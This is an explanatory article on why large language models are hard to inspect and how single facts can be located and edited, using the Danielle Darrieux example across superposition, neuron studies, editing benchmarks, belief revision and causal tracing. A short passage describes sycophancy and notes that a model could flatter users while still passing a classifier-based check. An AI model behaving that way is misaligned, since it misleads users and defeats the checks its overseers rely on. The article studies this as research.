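# The opacity of very large AI models, and methods for explaining and repairing single faults

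## Why large models are hard to inspect

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, which nobody sets by hand. Instead, a training process repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. The largest models have many billions of weights, and their builders cannot tell from these numbers why a model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find the reasons by studying the model's internal workings. Researchers in model editing try to change one behaviour by altering some of the weights, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

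Both groups do much of their work on very small test cases. Given the words "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", a typical model continues with "French", which is correct, since Darrieux was a French film actress. In CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements for testing edits, the target answer is "English". The target is false so that a model that gives it after an edit almost certainly got it from the edit. In an ordinary program, a programmer could find the line of source code that holds the fact and change it, but a language model has no such line.

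### From text to a next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Researchers call the vector at each position the residual stream. It is a running sum, since each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in without overwriting it. The values the model computes along the way are its activations, which differ from text to text, while the weights stay the same.

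Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from one position to another, so that a head working at "is" can bring in material from the position of "Darrieux". MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) process each position separately, and many researchers think that they store a large share of the model's facts. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, and what a neuron does is simple to state. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, the neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running sum:

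$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_j a_j \, w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the vector of neuron $j$, which is fixed in the weights, and $a_j$ is the neuron's activation on this text. In many recent models, $a_j$ is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When this product is negative, the neuron subtracts a multiple of its vector.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the running sum at the final position by one more table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "French" scores 9 and "English" scores 6, "French" is about twenty times as likely, because the ratio is $e^{3}$. Since the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum of contributions from individual heads and neurons, apart from a rescaling step. But these contributions alone don't fully explain where "French" came from, because each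 activation in the sum depends on everything that earlier layers added.

### Having the weights is not enough

Some models are hard to inspect because their owners keep the weights private, an obstacle a company could remove by publishing them. Outsiders can only send text in and read text out. Most published work on the insides of models therefore uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, and how far the results carry over to private models is partly guesswork. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous forum author testingthewaters (2026) regretted that outsiders cannot tell whether the latest techniques work on the laboratories' private designs, and guessed that at least some of them would.

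Publishing a model's weights would not explain how it works. Anthropic has every weight of its own Claude models, yet it states on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that the arithmetic of each neuron is simple and fully known, but that we don't know why all that arithmetic results in the model's behaviour. Anthropic wrote that this makes it hard to diagnose failures, fix them, or certify that a model is safe.

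The philosopher Carlos Zednik observed in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that developers of machine learning systems can usually look up every parameter, yet are often the first to ask for an explanation. Zednik starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. It follows that no system is opaque in itself. A bank clerk who enters data into a loan-scoring system needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on, while the engineer who maintains the system needs to identify the variables between input and output and intervene on them.

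A user who wants to know Darrieux's mother tongue can look it up without access to any neuron. Changing the model's answer requires knowing which weights to alter and what else depends on them, so even a model with public weights can be thoroughly opaque to someone trying to correct it.

Explanations also vary in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output or one narrow behaviour, such as the model's answering "French" after this one sentence, while a global explanation covers every possible input. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) makes a similar distinction between a finite set of known inputs and all inputs. A repair needs some of both. Finding the parts that produce "French" is a local task, but promising that nothing else will change requires a claim about all other inputs. Anthropic's interpretability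 team long pursued the global goal of decomposing whole models into parts that people can understand. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year towards work with nearer-term safety uses, such as finding the root cause of a particular unwanted behaviour.

### No design, and too many parts

Developers choose a system's architecture, learning algorithm and training data, but not the values of its weights. Zednik argues that they therefore do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. Programmers give source code named variables, modules and comments because people need to understand it. But training optimises prediction, so any clear separation of functions among the model's parts is at best a by-product. The weights also interact nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one depends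 on the values of many others.

Larger models are harder to inspect because more neurons matter on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion weights, must each keep active on every token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share falls from 37.9 percent of the neurons in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An analyst who spent one minute on each of those 286,000 neurons would need more than two working years for a single token. Software can do much of this reading, and increasingly does, but someone still has to condense its output into an explanation.

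### Superposition

Long lists would be tolerable if every entry meant one thing. The standard account of why entries might not is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, where a feature is some property of the text that the model represents. The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions. Let A stand for "this text concerns France", B for "film" and C for "cooking", and give them vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

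$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The overlap of two features is their dot product, which is −0.5 for every pair. A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the running sum with that feature's vector.

| Features present | Running sum | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
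|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, provided that the next layer treats negative readings as zero, which is roughly what a neuron's nonlinearity does. When two features are present, each is read at half strength, and when three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well when features seldom occur together, as is the case for most pairs of topics.

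The two coordinates are hard to interpret separately. The first is positive for France and negative for both film and cooking, so it has no single meaning. Editing is a worse problem. The three vectors add up to zero, so the three readings always do too, and no change to the running sum can raise one without lowering another. Suppose an editor adds the vector A to strengthen "France". On a text about France, the readings become 2, −1 and −1, and nothing seems wrong. But on a text that is only about film, which the editor had no reason to check, the reading of "film" drops from 1 to 0.5 and the reading of "France" rises to 0.5. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so overlaps can be far smaller than a half, but they also have far more features to overlap.

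This arithmetic assumes that a feature is a direction and that its strength is the distance along it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushed a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors in which each vector produced its own task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. If directions can behave like this, the toy example makes inspection look easier than it is.

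### The 2026 evidence on single neurons

For some years, much of the field gave up on interpreting neurons one by one because of superposition. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The usual example was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a much longer list. Strictly, an explanation in terms of these features describes the autoencoder's approximation of the model's activations.

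In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped to find the original examples, argued that the field had misread them. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 become easy to interpret when the network is given later architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data. Almost none were easy to interpret in the original. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for all kinds of cars where a larger network had several. If lack of room caused superposition, those neurons should have combined unrelated things instead.

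The essay's evidence on language models is more tentative. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron may have a different job at each of these two poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as natural growth from one root, but a stricter judge could count two jobs. Cammarata calls the overall account a working hypothesis, which seems about right.

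Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those blocks, prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is not the hardest test. The sparsity result is somewhat weaker than it first appeared, because the study left untouched a shared block that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that block, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from about 8 to about 18 percent.

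In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the running sum. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output does only one thing. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This requirement is milder than Cammarata's, since a neuron passes even if it does unrelated things on different occasions. The result also depends on the J-lens, a tool that translates activations into words by averaging their influence on what comes later over many positions in many texts.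 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) acknowledge in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some of those positions corrupts the average.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, reports reserved reactions to Cammarata's essay from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models is understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be true, because labeling each neuron doesn't explain how a few hundred thousand of them combine. Readable neurons would still help with repair, because a neuron's vector is part of the model's own weights, which an editor can change directly. In *Language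 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders.

### Redundancy

Even if an analyst can read every neuron and head, switching one off often does not make "French" go away. Later layers compute from whatever the running sum contains, so when one contribution is missing, their output changes, and that change can make up for the loss.

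Testing attention heads one at a time can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Head 1 puts "French" 3 points ahead of "English". Head 2, in a later layer, adds nothing when those 3 points are present and adds 2.5 points to the lead when they are missing. Switching off head 1 therefore reduces the lead by only half a point, and switching off head 2 doesn't change it. An analyst who switches off only one head at a time will conclude that neither matters much, but switching off both removes the entire lead.

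Facts seem to be stored across many neurons, in a form people can still interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For Darrieux, that would suggest a list of neurons related to France, the French language and perhaps French cinema, with no single neuron controlling the fact.

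The number of neuron combinations to test grows quickly with the number of suspected neurons. Adolfi and colleagues studied whether a network's output survives the removal of any group of up to $k$ neurons from a list of suspects. Each group takes one run of the model to test. A list of 20 neurons has at most about a million groups, which is feasible, but a list of 60 has up to about $10^{18}$, which is too many to test.

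### What complexity theory rules out

A basic problem in locating the parts of a network responsible for an output is finding a sufficient circuit, which is a set of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on an input $x$ when all the other neurons are switched off. Checking a candidate takes one run, but finding one may require searching through the subsets of neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model has roughly 37,000 neurons, so the number of subsets has about 11,000 digits.

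Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on a given input is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless P = NP. The problem moves up a level in difficulty if the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, because checking a candidate then means ruling out every input on which it might fail. It remains hard even if the network is shallow, if a circuit close to the smallest is enough, or if the algorithm only has to be right with high probability. The same barriers apply to the problem closest to editing, which is finding a small set of neurons whose activations, copied from another run, switch the answer on a whole set of prompts.

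These theorems concern the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). They are relevant to transformers, which contain MLP layers, but they do not show that "French" after "Darrieux" is a hard instance. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this, although they read the experimental evidence up to 2025 as pointing the other way. The neuron findings of 2026 give slightly more reason for hope, but readable neurons do not provide an algorithm for the search.

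In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The hypothesis holds that a standard logic puzzle, satisfiability, takes exponential time in the worst case. It is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which could be true even if the hypothesis is false, so a disproof would not undermine the NP-completeness results. Those results would, however, leave open the possibility of algorithms that are faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. The result about shallow networks rests on a separate assumption, for which the hypothesis is a main argument, so a disproof would somewhat weaken that result as evidence.

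Some less demanding searches take only polynomial time, such as finding neurons that fire on one set of texts and stay quiet on another, or finding a working circuit that contains a neuron whose removal breaks it. An analyst can find such a circuit by deleting neurons from the full network one at a time. The full network gives the answer and the empty one presumably does not, so some deletion must break it, and the circuit just before that deletion meets the requirement. That circuit may include any number of useless neurons. A common automated method similarly deletes components as long as the output barely changes, and Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why it often returns circuits that are larger than necessary or that fail on new inputs. Checking a circuit for the Darrieux sentence takes one run on that sentence and another for each rephrasing. Guaranteeing that the circuit works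 for all rephrasings is part of the harder problem one level up.

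## Deciding what a repair must change and what it must leave alone

To guarantee that a repair works for every rephrasing of the Darrieux question, we must first say which sentences count as rephrasings and what the model should answer to each. An exact statement of which outputs are correct for which inputs is called a specification. A complete specification is hard to write even for one fact about one actress.

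CounterFact specifies part of what an edit must change and what it must leave alone. *CollabEdit* (2024), a paper on merging several parties' edits, reprints the complete record for Danielle Darrieux. Besides the edited sentence, the record holds two rephrasings, ten prompts about other native speakers of French, ten about native speakers of English, and some openings for free text. Both rephrasings start with an irrelevant sentence, presumably to check that the new answer holds in a different context. One reads "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native", which could continue with "of" and a place name instead of a language. The ten prompts about French speakers cover eight politicians and writers, and no prompt in the record checks whether the model still identifies Darrieux as an actress.

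Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, use the same example to add a negated sentence and a true-or-false question. The negated sentence has no single right answer. After the edit, "French", "Dutch" and "Hungarian" would all be acceptable, and only "English" is certainly wrong. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, also count reversed questions, which give the object of a fact and ask for its subject. With these additions and a few related facts, the specification looks roughly like this:

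| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | French | English |
| (after an unrelated sentence) Danielle Darrieux spoke the language | French | English |
| The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not | anything but French | anything but English |
| True or false: the mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English | false | true |
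| Name a native speaker of English | Darrieux is wrong | Darrieux is acceptable, but so are many others |
| Which branch of the Indo-European languages does Darrieux's mother tongue belong to? | Romance | Germanic |
| What is the mother tongue of the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de…*? | French | English |
| The mother tongue of Léon Blum is | French | French |
| What was Danielle Darrieux's profession? | actress | actress |
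| Danielle Darrieux was born in | France | unclear |

The record includes the birthplace prompt as one of its openings for free text. The usual score for that text measures how closely its wording resembles texts about native English speakers, so a model that moves the birthplace to England may well score higher than one that leaves it in France, though it is less clear whether it should.

### Edit success, generalisation and locality

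Researchers condense such a list into a few numbers. Edit success is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question, and generalisation is how often it still does so when the question is rephrased. In the formulas that *CollabEdit* gives for CounterFact, the new answer only has to beat the old one:

$$P(\text{English}\mid\text{question}) > P(\text{French}\mid\text{question})$$

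If "English" gets 3 percent and "French" gets 2 percent, the edit counts as a success, although the model would most likely print another word. A stricter version requires "English" to be the most probable continuation. For Blum and the other French speakers, "French" must be more probable than "English".

The Blum test is one way to measure locality, which is how far behaviour on unrelated questions stays the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue for comparing the edited model with the original model instead of with an answer key:

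$$\mathcal{L}_d(q) = d\big(f_{\theta}(q),\, f_{\theta^*}(q)\big)$$

Here $f_{\theta}$ is the original model, $f_{\theta^*}$ is the edited one, $q$ is an unrelated question, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. One reason to compare the edited model's output with the original's, rather than with an answer key, is that a key listing "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" would mark "MIT" as wrong. But if the original model gave German as Blum's mother tongue, a perfectly local edit would preserve that mistake. That seems right for a repair, since the editor asked for only one change.

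The names of these measures vary. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses "reliability" to mean edit success and "generality" to mean generalisation. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), "locality" means confining the edit to a small subset of the weights, and "specificity" means changing only the targeted fact.

### Following an edit to other facts

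None of these numbers covers the Germanic branch or the lead actress. Researchers call the changes an edit implies for other facts its ripple effects. Two benchmarks from 2023 test for them.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the *MQuAKE* benchmark from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They link two to four triples into a chain, so that the object of each is the subject of the next, and ask for the last object without naming those in between. For example, one triple gives Boris Johnson as the British head of government and the next gives Carrie Johnson as his spouse, so the question is "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" If an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister, this answer has to change too. A model that has only learned to produce "Sunak" after the edited sentence will get it wrong. The benchmark has 9,218 test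 cases with invented changes and 1,868 with real ones, taken from differences between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata. They kept only chains whose unedited facts their main test model, GPT-J, could recall, so ignorance of those facts should not explain its wrong answers.

The position of the edited fact in the chain matters, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates MQuAKE questions that use the fact in the first step from those that use it in the second. The question about the language branch starts from Darrieux's mother tongue. The question about the film doesn't name Darrieux, so the model has to work out who the lead actress was before it can use her mother tongue.

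Each chain has a definite answer only because its builders decided which other facts to hold fixed. One test case makes James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The right answer to "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" then changes from Emeryville to Beijing. The test case does not cover what the first change would imply for the history of animation, given that Watt died in 1819.

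Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define the ripple effect as the set of all triples that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The size of this set is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe, since the country of the Colosseum and much else must follow, while giving the musician Prince another sibling is mild. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 questions each, and uses six tests:

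- *Logical generalisation* applies rules about relations. If Prince has a new sibling, that person also has Prince as a sibling.
- *Compositionality I* continues from the new object, for example to the new sibling's profession.
- *Compositionality II* reaches the edited subject from elsewhere, for example by asking for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records.
- *Subject aliasing* repeats the question under another name, such as Prince Roger Nelson.
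- *Preservation* checks that Prince's earlier siblings are still on the list.
- *Relation specificity* checks that facts independent of the edit, such as who Prince's mother was, stay as they were.

Preservation would matter for Darrieux if the edit added English to the languages she spoke. The model should still list French among them, since she had a career in French film.

Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations and stopped at facts two steps away from the edit. If every entity had 20 recorded facts, each leading to a new entity, there would be 400 facts two steps away and 8,000 three steps away. Most of these should not change, but somebody has to decide which ones should, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to automate this. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to carry an edit to the facts that follow from it. This helps where a rule exists, but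 some facts are related only by probability, such as a person's mother tongue and birthplace.

The benchmarks also barely test whether an edit stays within its intended scope. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) tried every available way of answering 1,689 queries from CounterFact, MQuAKE and a third dataset, and found no query that could be answered correctly only by ignoring the edit.

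### The problem of belief revision

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that model editing faces a more basic difficulty than missing data. Keeping a model's answers consistent after it learns something new is the problem of rational belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a solution. The classical theory, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, sets out rules for changing a set of believed sentences. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey, explains that these sets are idealised because they contain every logical consequence of their members. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the agent should give up those with the least explanatory power and informational value, but no single standard for identifying them is generally accepted.

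AGM also distinguishes revision from contraction, which *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes as removing a belief "without asserting its negation". An editor who only wants the model to stop answering "French" is asking for a contraction, but must still specify what the model should print instead.

Even a simple revision can leave several possibilities open. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning from a reliable source that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, which could mean that both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. The Darrieux edit is ambiguous in the same way. She might have grown up in England, or in France with English-speaking parents, and the answers about her birthplace and schooling depend on which is true.

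In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trace this to the old beliefs that an editor holds fixed, which they call the deduction anchor. Suppose the original model's knowledge includes the claims that Darrieux's parents spoke French at home and that a child's mother tongue is the language the parents speak at home. With an empty anchor, little follows from the edit except rewordings of it. If the anchor includes every old belief that does not contradict the edit on its own, it includes both claims, which together imply that her mother tongue was French. This contradicts the edit, which makes it English, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The editor therefore has to drop one of the claims, but the bare triple doesn't indicate which. Liu and colleagues propose describing an event instead. For Darrieux, this could be the discovery that her parents were English and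 spoke English at home, which would settle the question about her parents but not the one about her birthplace.

Most editing algorithms also receive only a sentence and its new ending, with no source for the claim, whereas a person told that the Space Needle is in London can ask who says so. Ordinary training may not account for sources much better. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a Llama model rated many training documents as highly synthetic, yet still changed its beliefs when trained on them.

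All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs to revise. Hase and colleagues point out that it may instead imitate the many disagreeing writers of its training text, or store text much as a database does. On the database view, nobody should expect the model to work out the consequences of an edit, and any inconsistency is the developers' fault. This is perhaps the most practical view for repair because it makes the job finite, but the editor then has to list the consequences.

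Hase and colleagues also built an artificial world in which a program can compute the right answers. They generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts, with known dependencies between some of them, such as that of a person's occupation on their place of education. They then trained a small transformer on this text and compared its probabilities with those of a Bayesian model that counts sentences. For an occupation, the Bayesian model averages over the possible schools $u$:

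$$P(\text{architect}) = \sum_u P(\text{architect}\mid u)\,P(u)$$

Suppose there are only two schools, A and B, and eight sentences say that a person attended A. The Bayesian model starts with one imaginary observation for each school, so the probability of A is 9/10. If 70 percent of people from A and 10 percent of people from B are architects, this person is an architect with probability 0.64. An edit that counts as 1,000 observations of B raises the probability of B to 1001/1010 and lowers the probability of "architect" to about 0.105. An edited language model should therefore change its answer about occupation by a known amount, but in the experiment it mostly failed to. The method works because Hase and colleagues wrote the dependencies between facts themselves, and no one has a list of those dependencies for the real world.

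Later papers have mostly kept the demanding standard or moved to a related question. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) still requires a coherent alternative world, so if the capital of France becomes Lyon, every related answer must fit that change. It reports that current methods fail to achieve this. *BeliefShift* (2026) cites the argument by Hase and colleagues, but studies how well a model tracks its users' changing beliefs.

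### Facts, rules and harmful tendencies

For a wrong fact, the correct answer is usually clear for the edited question and less clear for less closely related questions. Sometimes even the edited question has no clear answer. For example, CounterFact gives "actor" as the answer to a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession, but Hase and colleagues found that a Google search lists 13 professions for him.

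A rule can be much more exact. Suppose a model that writes program code sometimes closes a bracket with the wrong kind. A short program can detect every such error by reading the text from left to right and keeping a stack of the brackets that are still open. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket must match the top one, which the program then removes. After `f(x[1`, the next closing bracket must be `]`, because `[` is on top. The text also fails if any bracket is still open at the end. Brackets inside quotation marks need an exception, but the grammar of the programming language defines that too. These few instructions cover texts of any length, including ones that nobody has thought of, which no list of questions about Darrieux can do.

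Harmful tendencies, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the facts), are at the other extreme. *BeliefShift* distinguishes a change of belief caused by evidence from sycophantic drift, which comes from the model's own bias. Suppose a user writes that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and the model agrees. The model has behaved well if the user quoted a sound biography, but it has shown the fault if the user merely insisted, though its reply may be identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a checker would have to judge the evidence and, strictly speaking, find out why the model changed its answer.

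This difference decides what anyone can prove about a repair. A proof usually establishes a claim of the form

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } X,\quad S\big(x, f(x)\big) \text{ holds,}$$

where $X$ is a set of inputs, $f(x)$ is the model's output and $S$ is the specification. For a computer to check such a claim, $S$ must be decidable, meaning that some program always finishes and returns yes or no for any given input and output. The set $X$ needs an exact description as well. "All texts of up to 1,000 tokens" is exact, while "all rephrasings of the Darrieux question" is not.

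The bracket rule meets these conditions. So does a finite list of Darrieux questions with their permitted answers, although these can be checked without a proof by running the model on each question. Locality partly meets them, since a program can compare the old and new outputs without knowing which are true. But the editor still has to set the scope of the edit and decide how much change in the probabilities to tolerate.

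Developers can use a classifier as a proxy for a harmful tendency. The classifier is a second model that labels each reply as harmful or harmless. This makes $S$ decidable, but the proof then covers only the classifier's labels. If the classifier mistakes flattery for honest agreement, a model can flatter its users and still satisfy the proved claim.

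## Causal tracing: finding which components carry a fact

After deciding what the model should answer about Danielle Darrieux, an editor has to find the components that produce "French". Switching components off one at a time is unreliable, because later layers can compensate for a missing one. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead damaged the input until the model lost the answer, then restored activations from an undamaged run and measured how much of the answer returned. They called this causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching, which means replacing an activation with one from another run and measuring the effect.

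### The three runs

In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" normally, and the researcher saves every activation and the probability the model gives to "French".

In the *corrupted run*, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Danielle Darrieux" before the first layer. The other words are unchanged, so the model still receives a question about somebody's mother tongue but loses much of the information about whose, and the probability of "French" drops.

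The *restored run* repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher overwrites the activation at one chosen layer and position with its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual, from a mixture of clean and noisy values. Repeating this run for every layer and position gives a map of where restoring helps.

Meng and colleagues define two effects. The total effect is what the noise costs, and the indirect effect is what one restored activation brings back:

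$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(\text{French}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{French})$$

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{French}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{French})$$

Suppose "French" has probability 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.55 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring this activation recovers about 55 percent (0.30/0.55) of the lost probability.

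Such percentages overlap, so they need not add up to 100. The running sum at "Darrieux" after layer 15 is the sum after layer 14 plus what layer 15 added. If restoring one of these sums recovers 55 percent, restoring the other probably recovers about as much.

### What the 2022 experiment found

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, and 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run. Noise cut this to 8.47 percent, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. These are the largest average recoveries:

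| What they restored | Position | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum after layer 15 | last token of the subject | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten MLP layers around layer 17 | last token of the subject | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten attention layers | last token of the subject | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Ten attention layers around layer 32 | last token of the prompt | about 8.0 points | 43% |

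The late peak at the end of the prompt was expected, since the model predicts the next word from that position. The new finding was the early peak, which occurs in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers are responsible for the effect at the early site. They again restored the running sum at the last token of the subject, but this time froze the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers worked much as before. Freezing attention produced no such change. The middle MLP layers seem to turn a recognised name into something that yields the answer, and the later MLP layers at that position seem to matter much less.

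From this they proposed that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject at its last token and output facts about it. These outputs accumulate in the running sum, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact, and tested this by rewriting the weights of a single layer.

Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best run of ten MLP layers separately for each prompt, restoring it brought the answer's probability back to 23.6 percent on average, recovering about four fifths of the loss. The best fixed location recovered only 35 percent of the loss. Picking the best of many results always inflates the figure, but the best location also differs between facts. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token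 was "Windows", the first word of the name. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly the title "Madame".

Larger models gave similar maps. In GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), the MLP layers again mattered at the last token of the subject, but attention in the earliest layers mattered more than it did in GPT-2. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found the same early attention effect in GPT-J and suggested that it comes from the model combining the tokens of a name into one subject. In a freezing experiment like the one above, attention did not appear to be an important mediator of the recall itself, which supported this reading.

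### Choices that change the map

Anyone who repeats this on the Darrieux sentence has to make several decisions that the method doesn't settle.

Meng and colleagues corrupted the name with noise set to three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. With noise of one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly measure any recovery. An alternative is to replace the name with a similar one of the same length in tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped names, the peak hardly stood out and was a fifth to a half as high, depending on the settings.

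Part of the reason may be that the two corruptions remove different information. Swapping the name preserves the information that the subject is a person, so restoring an activation can only bring back what distinguishes Darrieux from her replacement. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark, whereas patching from an Italian translation identifies those that track the language.

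Noise may also disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the missing fact. Zhang and Nanda tested for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads the model uses for this task. Name movers attend to the right name and copy it to the output, while S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. After a swap, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the lost lead of "Mary" over "John". After noise, it recovered only about half, and the name movers still split their attention between the two names. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping wherever a suitable replacement exists, though they don't conclude that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

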